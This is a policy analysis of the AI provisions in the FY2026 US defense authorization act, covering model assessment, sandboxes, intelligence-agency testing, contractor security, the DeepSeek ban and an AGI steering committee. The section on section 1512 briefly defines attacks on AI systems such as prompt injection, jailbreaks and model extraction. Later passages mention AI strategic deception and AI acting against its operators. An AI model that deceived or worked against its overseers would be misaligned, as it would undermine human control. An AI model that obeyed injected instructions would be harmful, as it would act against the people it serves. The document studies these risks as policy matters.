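The FY2026 act requires a common method for assessing AI models, with deadlines, and security rules for the companies that supply them. This goes further than section 1544 of the FY2024 act, which ordered a process for checking the Department of Defense's AI against the department's own principles for responsible AI. In the FY2026 act, sections 1512, 1513 and 1532 to 1534 apply to the Department of Defense. Sections 6601 to 6604, in the division on intelligence, apply to the NSA and the other intelligence agencies.

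### A common method for assessing models

Section 1533 directs the Secretary of Defense to set up a cross-functional team, drawn from several offices, to write "a standardized assessment framework and governance structure" for the AI models the department uses. The framework is also meant to enable "rapid development or procurement". The full text is in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025).

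The CDAO leads the team. The other members come from these offices:

- the department's chief information officer;
- the AI and information chiefs of the Army, Navy and Air Force;
- the AI and information chiefs of the combatant commands and the Joint Staff;
- the under secretary for research and engineering;
- the senior acquisition official of each military department.

Nearly all of these people buy, build or run AI systems. Congress did not give a seat to the director of operational test and evaluation, who oversees independent testing of major weapons, but the Secretary can add any office.

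The framework must contain standards for how well models perform, requirements for documenting how developers built them, and procedures for testing them. It must also cover compliance with ethical principles, methods of assessment, and time limits for the department to validate a model. The security requirements must include FedRAMP, the federal program that approves cloud services. The framework must also allow the department to rely on other agencies' assessments, which could let it avoid repeating tests civilian experts have already run.

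The team decides what goes under each of these subjects. Congress set no minimum score for models and named no dangerous abilities that the team must test for, such as hacking or helping someone make a biological weapon.

The team must also set levels of assessment according to "ultimate use case-based risk", so the same model might need a light check for drafting memos and a demanding one for planning strikes. This is a sensible way to allocate effort, but it can miss risks that come from a model's capabilities, because a clerk given a very capable model for memos can also use it for other tasks.

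Some duties fall outside the team. The Secretary must designate "functional leads", organizations with the expertise to set standards in their area. The CDAO is the lead for business systems and gives the whole department guidance on commercial models, which include most frontier models.

The team was due by 1 June 2026 and the functional leads are due by 1 January 2027. The framework must be ready by 1 June 2027, which leaves the Secretary seven months to assess all of the department's "major" AI systems under it by the deadline of 1 January 2028.

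The Secretary must brief the defense committees within 30 days of completing each step, so a missed deadline does not itself trigger a briefing. Section 1533 also does not specify what happens to a system that performs poorly, whereas section 1544 of the FY2024 act requires the department to fix a failing system or stop using it.

### A model with 60 users

The firm duty to assess applies only to a "major artificial intelligence system". The minimum of 500 users is one of three conditions, and a system must meet all of them:

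1. It is part of, or materially affects, an information system that the department rates as high-impact, or one whose compromise would have "a serious adverse effect" on operations, assets or people.
2. At least 500 people in the department use it each year.
3. It supports military operations, training or planning, or the department's own functions, such as personnel and administration.

If the department put a frontier model on a classified network for 60 specialists who plan cyber operations, the model would meet the first condition because a break-in could do serious damage. It would meet the third because it supports military operations. But it would have too few users to count as major, so section 1533 would not require the Secretary to assess it by January 2028. A personnel system that 600 clerks use to handle sensitive records would probably count as major.

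The specialists' model would still be subject to some checks, because the team's guidelines for future models, its process for approving uses, and the testing process from the FY2024 act have no minimum number of users. But it would have no deadline that Congress can enforce.

Much also depends on what the department counts as a system. Kraus reports that in December 2025, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth launched GenAI.mil, a platform that offers the military generative AI from companies such as Google and xAI. Such a platform should easily pass 500 users. If the 60 specialists used a special version of a model that also ran on GenAI.mil, the department could count the two as one system or as separate systems. Counting them as one might not help much, since an assessment of a general chatbot would reveal little about what the same model can do with hacking tools.

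The definition also excludes any system that the department uses only for research, development, testing or evaluation and has not deployed for operations. This exclusion makes sense for a half-finished prototype but is harder to defend for a very capable model that staff are testing on sensitive data, because someone could steal or misuse the model before deployment.

Basumallik and colleagues object to both exclusions. They want Congress to ask how the department will judge the performance, security and ethics of the excluded systems, and possibly to require standards for them in a later act.

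### Slow dates and loose terms

Events in the six months after the act became law strengthen Basumallik and colleagues' complaint about the long timetable in section 1533. In February 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, a frontier AI developer, had a dispute over contract terms. On 5 June, President Trump's National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 ordered the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to revise their procurement within 120 days so that they could quickly bring in the most advanced models from several vendors. That period ended on 3 October 2026, eight months before the assessment framework is due. Basumallik and colleagues write that it is unclear how the department will fit the memorandum and the framework together.

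They also object that Congress did not define "governance structures" or "use case-based risk", and they think it could at least have listed what the team should consider. The vague terms and distant dates together make it hard for the committees to tell whether the team is doing well.

There is a reasonable case for leaving the detail to the department, because a performance threshold in a statute can be out of date within a year and only Congress can change it. Basumallik and colleagues accept part of this case. They compare section 1533 with the California and New York laws that require frontier developers to be transparent without setting technical thresholds. The law firm Freshfields points out in *AI Supply Chain and Security* that the new bodies have wide discretion, but that Congress listed what their rules must address.

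The user threshold supports the case for discretion, because it is the one number Congress fixed and it excludes the 60 specialists. But the team can't change the definition of a major system by itself. It can only ask for more than the law requires. Congress could have closed the gap, and still left the technical judgment to the department, with a short list of risk factors that included what a model can do as well as how many people use it.

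Americans for Responsible Innovation says it helped section 1533 survive the final negotiations, and values the section for making oversight a lasting part of the department. The section's closing provisions partly support this view. The team ends on 31 December 2030, but by June 2030 the Secretary must choose an office to take over its duties, and must then report on that office's work annually for three years.

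### Sandboxes

The cross-functional team's work concerns models the department uses or is considering, and Section 1534 provides for digital sandboxes where staff can try them out. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1534 ("Digital sandbox environments for artificial intelligence")* (2025) describes a task force, led by the CDAO, that the Secretary had to establish by 1 April 2026. The task force must identify what users across the department need, match those needs with existing tools, and write guidance for people at every skill level. It ends on 1 January 2030.

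Before an information system can run on a Pentagon network, a senior official must formally accept its risks by granting an "authority to operate". These approvals are a well-known source of delay. The task force must identify them for the common parts of a sandbox and simplify them where it can.

The section is more about learning to use AI than about finding its faults, although sandboxes must let staff build, train and evaluate models. Basumallik and colleagues praise its attention to employees with little technical knowledge, but object that Congress did not explain how the department should decide when an experiment is ready to leave the sandbox for real operations. That decision also matters for section 1533, because a system that has never left the sandbox would normally fall under the research exclusion and could become a major system once it moves into operations.

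### Testing in the intelligence agencies

Congress set looser duties for the intelligence agencies, but with no user threshold. Under section 6602, the head of each agency must "track and evaluate" the performance of the AI it buys or builds. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6602 ("Artificial intelligence development and usage by intelligence community")* (2025) lists eight qualities to evaluate: efficacy, safety, fairness, transparency, accountability, appropriateness, lawfulness and trustworthiness. If the 60 specialists worked for an intelligence agency, its head would have to evaluate their model, but with no deadline or common framework.

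Tracking can mean very little in practice, and the negotiators gave some idea of what they had in mind. The Senate Intelligence Committee's explanatory statement lists as a minimum:

- recording where training data came from, as far as the information is readily available;
- continuing to test systems, including in real-world conditions;
- setting conditions for retraining a system or taking it out of service;
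- monitoring a system after the contract award to see whether it achieves its purpose.

The statement introduces the list as the committees' view, a softer form of words than the directions elsewhere in the same document.

The rest of Section 6602 covers sharing and buying AI. By 18 December 2026, the intelligence community's chief information officer must identify common AI systems that other agencies could reuse with little change. Agencies must then adopt policies to promote sharing the code and model weights as far as practical. The chief information officer must also provide template contract terms that reduce dependence on any one vendor's proprietary technology.

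Section 6603 covers models that anyone can use, such as commercial chatbots, when an agency runs them on classified networks. The agencies' AI policies must apply to these models "to the greatest extent possible". The intelligence community's chief AI officer, or another officer the Director of National Intelligence picks, must write testing standards "in proportion to risk". The section also requires standards for a secure computing environment where agencies can test a model before they buy it.

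Section 6603 lists machine translation, object detection and object recognition as example uses, all of which were familiar well before ChatGPT. The list is not exhaustive, so the standards can also cover language models and AI agents. Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions* calls the framework in these two sections "threadbare" compared with the Biden White House's 2024 guidance, which named specific risks that national security agencies should reduce.

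Section 6603 also has a clause on political bias. According to the text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6603*, nothing in the new rules authorizes an intelligence officer to direct a vendor to alter a model "to favor a particular viewpoint". The clause prevents officials from using section 6603 as their authority for such an order but does not itself forbid one, although AGORA's summary describes it as a prohibition.

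### Protecting the Pentagon's own AI

Section 1512 gave the Secretary 180 days, until 16 June 2026, to develop and implement a cybersecurity policy for AI across the department. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) lists seven threats the policy must address:

- **Model serialization attacks.** An attacker hides harmful code in the file that stores a model, and the code runs when someone loads it.
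- **Model tampering.** Someone alters the model itself.
- **Data leakage.** The system reveals information that it should keep private.
- **Adversarial prompt injection.** An attacker places instructions in material the model will read, such as an email or a web page.
- **Model extraction.** Someone copies a model, or learns how it works, by questioning it many times.
- **Jailbreaks.** A user words a request so that the model ignores its safeguards.
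- **Supply chain attacks.** An attacker compromises a component before it reaches the department.

This list is much more specific than the definition of counter-AI techniques that Congress wrote a year earlier, which did not mention tampering. It covers attacks and data leaks, but not harmful actions that a system takes when nobody has attacked it.

The policy must also cover security throughout a system's life, testing, auditing, and staff training. Separately, the Secretary had to review the department's current practices and report to the Armed Services Committees by 31 August 2026. The report had to assess the risks of "authorized and unauthorized" AI software. Unauthorized software here means tools that employees use without permission, some of which might come from foreign countries of concern.

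### Contractors, and the cost of delay

Section 1513 affects AI companies more directly than the other provisions in this group. It requires the Secretary to write a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for the AI the department acquires. The Secretary must then amend the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement, the Pentagon's contract rulebook, "or take other similar action", so that contractors have to follow the framework.

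AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) defines the covered technology to include a system the department has acquired, along with its source code, model weights, training data, development methods and the software used to evaluate it. The section covers companies with a Pentagon contract to develop, deploy, store or host such a system. A developer that sells the Pentagon a frontier model could therefore have to protect that model's weights on its own servers. The section does not cover companies without such a contract, and it probably does not cover a new model that a contractor has trained but not yet sold to the department, even though a foreign spy might value that model most.

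The framework must cover insider threats, staff training, poisoned training data, counterfeit parts, tampering, theft, and the monitoring and reporting of incidents. Protection must be proportional to the harm that theft of the technology or tampering with it would cause. Congress told the Secretary to prioritize "the most highly capable artificial intelligence systems" that are likely to interest hackers. The strictest level must provide protection similar to that of national security systems, the networks the government uses for intelligence and military command.

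Section 1513 does not define "highly capable," but unlike the user threshold in section 1533, the phrase directs the most effort to the most capable systems, whoever uses them. The model used by the 60 specialists would be a strong candidate for the strictest rules under section 1513 but would fall outside the mandatory assessment in section 1533.

Congress also worried about burdening companies. The rules must be "narrowly tailored" to what each contractor does, so a company that only hosts a model shouldn't have the same duties as the company that trained it. The framework must build on existing standards, including NIST's standards and the Pentagon's cybersecurity certification program for contractors. The Secretary must consult industry and universities.

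The Secretary must also weigh "the costs of slowing the development and deployment" of AI against the benefits of reducing security risks. Congress did not say which should take priority in a close case. It asked for rules that let the department compare competing requirements "in a transparent manner", but it did not require the department to publish the comparison.

On 9 January 2026, 22 days after the act became law, Hegseth issued an AI strategy memo that favors speed over caution. It includes the line "speed wins" and argues that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the degree to which an AI system does what its developers and users intend. According to Kraus, the strategy calls for treating trade-offs over risk "as if we were at war". It also sets up a "Barrier Removal Board" to target anything that slows AI adoption.

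The memo cannot repeal the statute, so Hegseth still has to write the framework and apply it to contractors. But Congress left the comparison to the Secretary, and the memo shows how Hegseth approaches it. Basumallik and colleagues take the memo as a preview of the department's eventual position. They think Congress may have to press for evidence that the Secretary seriously considered threats such as tampering.

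Kraus is less concerned about security. He thinks the Pentagon and Congress broadly agree on it, since Hegseth said in January that responsible AI includes AI "employed securely". He expects more trouble over section 1533, because the assessment framework could end up focusing less on safety than its text suggests.

Kraus's distinction is persuasive. A department that wants to stay ahead of China has its own reasons to stop China from stealing American models, even if security takes some time. Documentation, testing and ethics reviews also take time, and an official in a hurry may see less immediate benefit from them. The strictest security rules are still likely to cause conflict, because they would be expensive and would apply to the companies whose models the Pentagon wants soonest.

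Americans for Responsible Innovation, which lobbied for section 1513, argues that contract rules give vendors a market reason to build security in from the start. The strength of that incentive depends on how much a company wants the Pentagon's business.

### Guidance against theft by foreign states

Section 6601 reaches beyond contractors, but only with advice. It adds a task to the NSA's AI Security Center, which Congress had put into law a year earlier. The text that the U.S. Congress (2025) enacted calls for guidance to defend AI technologies from theft "by nation-state adversaries". The NSA's director must do the following:

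- find vulnerabilities in "advanced artificial intelligence technologies", especially problems that are peculiar to protecting AI from theft or sabotage;
- identify the parts of the AI supply chain, or of a model's development, that would help an adversary make progress on advanced AI or compromise American systems;
- propose strategies for detecting, resisting and recovering from such attacks.

Section 6601 does not define the technologies it covers or list dangerous capabilities. Two separate bills on the same subject did both. In June 2025, Representative Darin LaHood and three colleagues from both parties introduced U.S. Congress' *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (2025), a House bill for an "AI Security Playbook". Senators Todd Young and Mark Kelly followed in November with U.S. Congress' *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness Act of 2025* (2025).

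Both bills defined the covered technologies as advanced AI, from companies or government, with critical capabilities that would, in the judgment of the NSA's director, create "a grave national security threat" if a hostile state or another well-resourced group obtained them. As examples they gave systems that "match or exceed human expert performance" in these fields:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear matters;
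- cyber offense;
- model autonomy;
- persuasion;
- research and development;
- self-improvement.

The enacted section differs from the bills on other points as well.

| Point | House bill, June 2025 | Senate bill, November 2025 | Section 6601 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technologies | Advanced AI with dangerous capabilities | The same | "Advanced" AI, with no definition |
| Attackers | States and other well-resourced groups able to steal the technology | The same, with sabotage added | States only |
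| Contact with AI developers | Required | Required | Allowed, if voluntary |
| Government's role in development | A study of building advanced AI in a secure government setting | Not covered | Not covered |
| Reports to Congress | After 90 and 270 days | After 180 and 365 days | None |

The House intelligence bill also had a section titled "AI security playbook", according to the contents list published by the U.S. Congress. The enacted wording is closer to the Senate bill, which also covered sabotage and the AI supply chain.

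An advantage of leaving out the definition is that the NSA can write guidance for any advanced model without first determining that its theft would be a grave threat. But the bills would have described in law what makes a model dangerous, including the ability to improve itself. The word "advanced" doesn't specify any of this, and without a deadline or a report to Congress, the NSA could also interpret it narrowly for years.

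The act also omits the bills' definition of theft, which covered copying a model by exploiting "public interfaces". That would include extracting a model through a commercial chatbot. The NSA can still treat such extraction as theft, but it doesn't have to.

The director must publish the guidance but chooses who receives it and at what level of classification. A start-up with no cleared staff might see only part of it. The director may also work with companies and researchers who volunteer and give them computing resources for work on "model safety and security". This provision keeps a small part of the research test bed that negotiators left out of the FY2025 act.

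### The ban on DeepSeek

Section 1532 protects the department by excluding certain AI products. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1532* gives the Secretary 30 days, until 17 January 2026, to require the removal of "covered artificial intelligence" from the department's systems and devices. The term covers any AI developed by DeepSeek or its funder, High Flyer, and AI from any entity that High Flyer owns, funds or supports, or in which it holds at least a 20 percent stake. Contractors may not use this AI on Pentagon contracts, but the section does not stop them from using it in other work.

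The section is weaker on other companies. The Secretary only had to "consider" guidance to remove AI from a wider group of developers, where the Secretary finds that it poses a national security risk. The group includes companies based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, companies under those countries' unmitigated control or influence, and companies on certain US government lists. Any such guidance would automatically extend the ban to contractors. The Congressional Research Service's summary describes the prohibition as already covering systems from those four countries, which is broader than the act's text.

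The Secretary may waive the ban case by case on four grounds:

- scientifically valid research;
- evaluation, training, testing or analysis for national security;
- counterterrorism, counterintelligence and other operational military activities;
- "mission critical functions".

An exception for testing was necessary because American officials cannot measure Chinese progress without running Chinese models. The last ground for a waiver is broad enough to cover almost any important task. The Secretary must take the steps he or she considers necessary to reduce the risks of a waiver, but section 1532 does not require notice to Congress.

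The ban clearly covers models that DeepSeek developed, but the text leaves open how much an American company must change one before the product counts as its own. This is a practical problem because DeepSeek publishes the weights of many of its models, and an American company can adapt them and sell the result under its own name.

Section 6604 is a narrower ban for the intelligence agencies. The Director of National Intelligence had 60 days, until 16 February 2026, to write standards requiring the removal of "the DeepSeek application or any successor application or service" from the agencies' national security systems, including those that contractors run for them. The standards must allow exceptions for research and national security, with measures to reduce the risk. The section does not cover High Flyer's other products. An agency that ran DeepSeek's published weights on its own software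 might also argue that it wasn't using the application. For the intelligence agencies inside the Pentagon, such as the NSA, section 1532 largely closes that gap.

### What has been carried out

Several of the act's dates had passed by early December 2026, but few of the results have to be public.

| Due | Duty | What Congress receives |
|---|---|---|
| 17 January 2026 | Order DeepSeek and High Flyer AI off Pentagon systems | No report required |
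| 16 February 2026 | Write standards for removing DeepSeek at the intelligence agencies | No report required |
| 1 April 2026 | Set up the sandbox task force | A briefing, due 1 August |
| 1 June 2026 | Set up the model assessment team | A briefing within 30 days of setting it up |
| 16 June 2026 | Put the AI cybersecurity policy in place | A report on current practices, due 31 August |
| 16 June 2026 | Give an update on security rules for contractors | The update itself |

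In July 2026, Basumallik and colleagues listed the June dates for the assessment team and the contractor rules but didn't report whether the department had met them. GenAI.mil, the January strategy and the June memorandum on buying advanced models are the best-documented steps, and all three concern adoption. This does not show that the department has neglected testing, because it could have set up the team and briefed the committees without telling anyone else.

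Section 1513 should eventually be easier to track. Changes to the Pentagon's contract rulebook normally go through public notice and comment, so companies and researchers would see the security requirements in draft. But Congress set no deadline for the framework or the contract rules. It asked only for the June update and an implementation plan in which the department sets its own timelines.

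## What does the FY2026 act say about artificial general intelligence?

Congress refers to artificial general intelligence (AGI) in section 1535 of the FY2026 act, which creates the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. Unlike section 1533, this section deals mostly with future AI. It requires some of the Pentagon's most senior officials to plan for AI systems that do not exist yet, including any that "approach or achieve" AGI, and to report to Congress by 31 January 2027.

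Section 1535 places requirements only on the Pentagon, and they expire on 31 December 2027. It does not direct the Pentagon to build AGI, although the US-China commission had asked Congress to fund AGI development 13 months before the act became law.

### Who sits on the committee

The Secretary of Defense had to set up the committee by 1 April 2026. The text, which the Emerging Technology Observatory reproduces, gives seats to 13 officials by title. The deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are co-chairs. The others are:

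- the second-ranking officers of the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force and Space Force, and the vice chief of the National Guard Bureau;
- the under secretaries for acquisition and sustainment, for research and engineering, and for intelligence and security;
- the comptroller, who manages the department's budget;
- the CDAO.

The Secretary can add members from the military departments, other parts of the Pentagon and innovation centers in the defense innovation ecosystem. The innovation centers could bring in outsiders, because Congress defined an innovation ecosystem as a regional network of companies, universities and government bodies. All other members come from the Pentagon. Neither the Department of Energy, which runs the national laboratories, nor NIST has a seat. The list also leaves out the under secretary for policy, who takes part in both approval reviews for autonomous weapons,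 though the Secretary could add that official.

### Six responsibilities

In paraphrase, the committee must do the following:

1. **Policy.** Formulate "a proactive policy" for evaluating, adopting and governing AI systems more advanced than any that exist, and for reducing their risks. This includes systems that approach or achieve AGI.
2. **Forecast.** Analyze where the technologies that could enable AGI are heading, over several time horizons. Congress listed frontier models, world models (which learn to predict how an environment will change), "agentic algorithms" (which let software plan and take a series of actions), computing modeled on the brain, cognitive science, infrastructure and new chip designs.
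3. **Adversaries' progress.** Assess how adversaries might develop and use AI, including "any pursuit or development" of AGI.
4. **Operational effects.** Analyze what "advanced or general purpose" AI would do to the department's technology, doctrine, training and resources if the department built it into its networks, and how it might affect future commanders.
5. **Strategy.** Develop a strategy for adopting, governing and overseeing "advanced or general purpose" AI.
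6. **Defense.** Analyze the threats from adversaries' use of advanced AI, including AGI, and develop ways to counter them.

Four of the six duties mention AGI by name. The duties on operational effects and strategy instead refer to "general purpose" AI, which already exists in commercial chatbots that can draft letters, write code and summarize reports. Basumallik and colleagues paraphrase both duties as covering advanced AI and AGI, which is accurate but incomplete, because the wording also includes the chatbots now on GenAI.mil. The strategy therefore covers more than the policy, which concerns only systems more advanced than today's. It also has no minimum number of users, so it could cover the cyber model with 60 users that falls outside the mandatory assessment in section 1533.

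The act requires the committee to formulate a policy, but it doesn't require anyone to issue it, and the Secretary can ignore it. A policy that the Pentagon had not turned into a directive or instruction by the end of 2027 would have no official standing.

The committee must meet at least once every three months. The deputy secretary must send the report on its findings to the congressional defense committees and publish the unclassified part. The department may put sensitive material in a classified annex, and Congress set no date for publication. Still, few of the act's other AI provisions require anything the public will be able to read.

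The committee's report is due four months before the assessment framework in section 1533, so the committee is supposed to work out how to evaluate future systems before the department has decided how to evaluate its current ones. The CDAO and the under secretary for research and engineering belong to both the committee and the section 1533 group, but section 1535 doesn't otherwise require the two groups to coordinate.

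### Senator Rounds's version

On 31 July 2025, Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota, one of the four senators behind the Senate's 2023 AI amendment, introduced *S. 2604* (U.S. Senate, 2025), a bill to create an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee". The table compares the bill with the section that Congress enacted less than five months later.

| Clause | S. 2604 | Section 1535 |
|---|---|---|
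| Name | Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee | Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee |
| Subject | AGI | "advanced artificial intelligence capabilities" |
| Chairs and members | The 13 officials, with additions by the Secretary | The same |
| Policy for future systems | None | A policy for "evaluation, adoption, governance, and risk mitigation" |
| Forecast | The "current trajectory" of technologies that would support AGI | The "forecasted trajectory", over several time horizons, of technologies that could enable AGI |
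| Adversaries' progress | Their path "towards the goal of achieving" AGI | Their possible uses of AI, including any pursuit of AGI |
| Military effects | The "applications and implications" of AGI | The effects of advanced or general purpose AI on networks, doctrine, training, resources and commanders |
| Strategy | Adoption of AGI | "risk-informed adoption, governance, and oversight" of advanced or general purpose AI |
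| Guardrails | Ethical and policy | Ethical, policy and technical, to maintain human decision making and prevent misuse |
| Human override | None | An assessment that covers people's ability to override AI |
| Resources | Includes purchase commitments, financing arrangements, loans and loan guarantees | "broad resource requirements", including funding, personnel and infrastructure |
| Partnerships | Ways of adopting AGI through public-private partnerships | None |
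| Threats | Adversaries' use of AGI | Adversaries' use of advanced AI, including AGI |
| Meetings | No rule | At least once every three months |
| Report and sunset | 31 January 2027 and 31 December 2027 | The same |
| Definition of AGI | Yes | No |
| Definition of AI | No | Section 238(g) of the FY2019 act |

Most of the machinery came through intact. Congress kept Rounds's members, chairs, dates and rules on publishing the report, and added the quarterly meetings.

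The committee's subject changed more. Rounds made AGI the subject of all five of his committee's duties, so an official who thought AGI was impossible or decades away could have dismissed its work as premature. Section 1535 puts AGI at the far end of a range of AI capabilities, which leaves the committee plenty to study even if AGI never arrives.

Congress also dropped the assumption that adversaries were heading toward AGI. Rounds's wording would have had the committee measure how far they had come, while the enacted text leaves open whether they are trying. The open question is better for an intelligence assessment because a rival might gain more from putting ordinary AI into its weapons and logistics than from racing to build AGI.

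#### The money

In Rounds's version, the strategy had to identify the resources for adopting AGI, including "new or novel funding mechanisms". One possible mechanism is a purchase commitment, in which the government promises to buy something before it exists, which helps the seller raise money to build it. Another is a loan guarantee, in which the government promises to repay a private lender if the borrower can't. If the Pentagon used these tools for AI, it would help finance a developer or a data center as well as buy a service from one. Rounds's bill only asked for a strategy and would not have given the Pentagon any power to lend, but a recommendation from the deputy secretary and the vice chairman could have led to a request to Congress for that power.

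The enacted version instead requires the committee to describe the funding, staff and infrastructure that AI will need and to set measurable goals, to help the department with its own budgeting. It does not prevent the committee from proposing loans.

#### Risk and human control

Rounds included "ethical and policy guardrails" in his strategy, but Section 1535 goes much further. It adds the policy on governance and risk, and it extends the strategy from adoption to governance and oversight. It also requires technical guardrails, and it states that the guardrails are meant to prevent misuse and maintain "appropriate human decision making".

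The act requires the guardrails to maintain human decision making only "to the extent practical". It also tells the committee, when assessing how AI might affect commanders, to consider people's ability to override AI through technical, policy or other controls. The committee doesn't have to recommend that every system allow override, and the department doesn't have to build it in.

Congress framed the assessment in terms of "mission command", the military practice of giving subordinates a goal and letting them decide how to reach it. A commander who delegates to an AI system in this way may not notice in time that it has chosen a bad method.

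The duties on threats concern what adversaries might do with AI. Congress did not name the danger of an AI system acting against its own operators, but the committee could cover it under the policy on risk and the passage on override.

### Where the changes were made

Rounds introduced his bill, S. 2604, too late for it to have been the source of the Senate committee's text. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Senate Armed Services Committee reported its FY2026 bill to the Senate on 15 July 2025, 16 days before S. 2604 appeared. One likely explanation is that the committee's bill already contained a version of the idea, which Rounds then published separately, as he had done with his AI bug bounty in 2023.

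The idea may instead have entered the bill on the Senate floor. On 4 September, Senator Roger Wicker, the committee's chair, offered a substitute that combined the committee's text with additional provisions. The Senate considered dozens of amendments before it passed a modified version in October. LegiPlex's *US Federal Senate Bill SB2604* (2025), a page on a bill-tracking site, lists the Senate's defense bill as a companion to S. 2604, which is consistent with either possibility.

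The House had its own version, section 235, which the contents list in Bill Sponsor's *House Bill 3838* (2025) lists as "Initiative on studying advanced artificial intelligence, national security, and strategic competition". The title mentions advanced AI but not AGI, so the broader subject of the final section may have come from the House, though a title alone is weak evidence.

Americans for Responsible Innovation traces the final text to both this section and section 1626 of the Senate bill, but doesn't say which parts came from which chamber.

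The wording is better evidence that the enacted list came from Rounds's text or from a draft he was also using. Four of the duties in Rounds's list begin with a verb ending in "-ing" ("analyzing" three times and "developing" once), but the one on adversaries begins with "assess". The enacted list has the same inconsistency in the same duty, which would be hard to explain otherwise. Someone also edited the text in places, changing Rounds's "infrastructure needs" to "infrastructure needs for infrastructure required to support" new AI systems.

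All the changes in the table were in the compromise text of 8 December. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* quotes that text's new language on risk and human override, and takes a definition of AGI from IBM. Either the wording changed between the end of July and early December, or the committee's version had always differed from Rounds's bill. None of these accounts attributes a particular change to the Senate floor, the House or the final negotiations, or explains why the definition and the funding tools were removed. The Emerging Technology Observatory lists section 1535 as proposed on 14 March 2025, but that is probably the date of S. 1071, the unrelated bill used to pass the final act.

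### Planning for systems "more advanced than any existing"

The committee's policy must cover AI systems "more advanced than any existing" ones, but Congress didn't specify the date for deciding which systems count as existing. Suppose the committee finishes its policy in January 2027 and calls for extra testing of such systems, and a company releases a model in April that is more advanced than any before it. If "existing" means existing when the committee finished the policy, the April model needs the extra tests. If it means existing when an official applies the policy, the model already exists by the time the Pentagon considers buying it, so neither it nor any other model would ever need the extra tests.

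The duty to plan for adopting these systems makes sense only under the earlier date, and the committee will presumably read it that way. It would still be wise to write the date down. Another problem is that the Pentagon may not know about a model that a company has trained but not released.

The act also gives no scale for "more advanced". A new model can be the best at writing software but worse than older ones at interpreting satellite images. The committee could use general benchmarks, the computing power used in training, or performance on particular military tasks, and each would produce a different list of systems.

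AGI might have given the policy a fixed point at the top of the range, but only with a definition, and definitions differ:

| Definition | Standard | Range |
|---|---|---|
| S. 2604, July 2025 | Has "the potential to match or exceed human intelligence" | "most cognitive tasks" |
| IBM, as quoted by DefenseScoop | Can "match or exceed the cognitive abilities of human beings" | "any task" |
| US-China commission, November 2024 | At least as good as humans | Every cognitive domain |
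| Harrigan, June 2026 | Matches or exceeds "human expert performance" | "a wide variety of domains" |

A system might be better than specialists at hacking, biology and AI research, but worse than a new employee at learning an ordinary office job over several months. It would fail the definitions from IBM and the US-China commission, but it could well meet the one in Harrigan, whose list of domains includes cyber offense, biological applications, research and self-improvement. Whether it met Rounds's definition would depend on what counts as "most" tasks, and on the word "potential", which could include a system that had not yet come close to matching people at most tasks. From the Pentagon's point of view, this system might be the most dangerous of all, whether or not it counted as AGI.

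For this reason, the missing definition does less harm in section 1535 than it would in a ban or a licensing rule. The section doesn't require companies to determine whether their models are AGI, and none of its deadlines depend on when AGI arrives. The committee can plan for the hacking system without deciding whether it counts as AGI. Congress also avoided writing a definition in 2025 that might have looked wrong by 2027.

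Leaving AGI undefined still has drawbacks. A committee that wanted to do little could adopt the strictest definition available, conclude that AGI is remote and spend a page on it. If another Pentagon office used a looser definition, Congress couldn't compare their findings. To address this, Harrigan proposed an amendment to the FY2027 act that would define AGI in the statute and have the Pentagon keep its own definitions for "tiers" of AGI, with emphasis on abilities such as advanced hacking, acting autonomously and strategic deception. The steering committee could do the same in its report without a new law.

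Official summaries of section 1535 also differ in how they treat AGI. The House Armed Services Committee's *Innovation and Technology Legislative Summary* says the act requires a policy framework for advanced AI "including artificial general intelligence", under a heading about safe, mission-driven adoption of AI. The Congressional Research Service's one-sentence description of the section covers advanced AI strategy, resources and the technology's effects, but does not mention AGI.

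### What is known about implementation

The clearest sign of interest from Congress came four weeks before the committee was due to exist. On 3 March 2026, Senator Jim Banks, a Republican from Indiana, wrote to Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth about the committee. His letter is in the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (2026). He wrote that DeepSeek had caught much of the national security community by surprise the year before, and he suggested six areas of work:

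- **Chinese progress.** Which companies, scientists and suppliers of computing power matter most, how far China is behind the United States, and whether American officials can predict what a Chinese model will be able to do before its release.
- **Chinese thinking.** Who shapes the debate on advanced AI in China, and how its leaders see the opportunities and risks of AGI and superintelligence.
- **Rapid capability amplification.** Whether AI could become so good at AI research that progress speeds up sharply, whether that could give one country a lasting lead, and how the United States would detect that China was close to it.
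- **Security practices.** How leading Chinese developers check their systems for national security risks, compared with American documents such as OpenAI's preparedness framework.
- **Sabotage.** How China might disable or manipulate the development of frontier AI in the United States, and what defenses exist.
- **Covert development.** Whether the United States could find secret data centers in China from signs such as power use, cooling and shipments of chips.

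These questions are much more specific than the statute. Section 1535 doesn't mention AI that speeds up AI research, although that possibility is one of the main reasons some people expect AGI to matter so much. Banks also proposed that the committee tell the intelligence agencies what it most needs to know, which would make up for some of its narrow membership.

But all six areas are about China. They help the committee with its duties on forecasting, adversaries and threats, and give it little to use in its work on guardrails, human override or the effects on American commanders. The letter is not binding. Banks asked for a staff-level briefing within 60 days, by 2 May.

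As of 30 June 2026, Basumallik and colleagues had found no public sign that the department had set up the committee by the April deadline or that the committee had met. They caution against reading too much into this, because the department doesn't have to tell Congress or the public about either step. They suggest that regular briefings like those in section 1533 would have helped.

The committee does not appear to have been announced by early December. On 23 September the CDAO, Cameron Stanley, who has a seat on it, rejected calls to slow AI development as "unilateral disarmament", according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*. He said that up to 2 million people a week were using GenAI.mil, compared with perhaps 80,000 who had used AI across the department before its launch. He acknowledged that any new technology carries risks, but the remarks MeriTalk reports were about adoption and keeping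 ahead of China.

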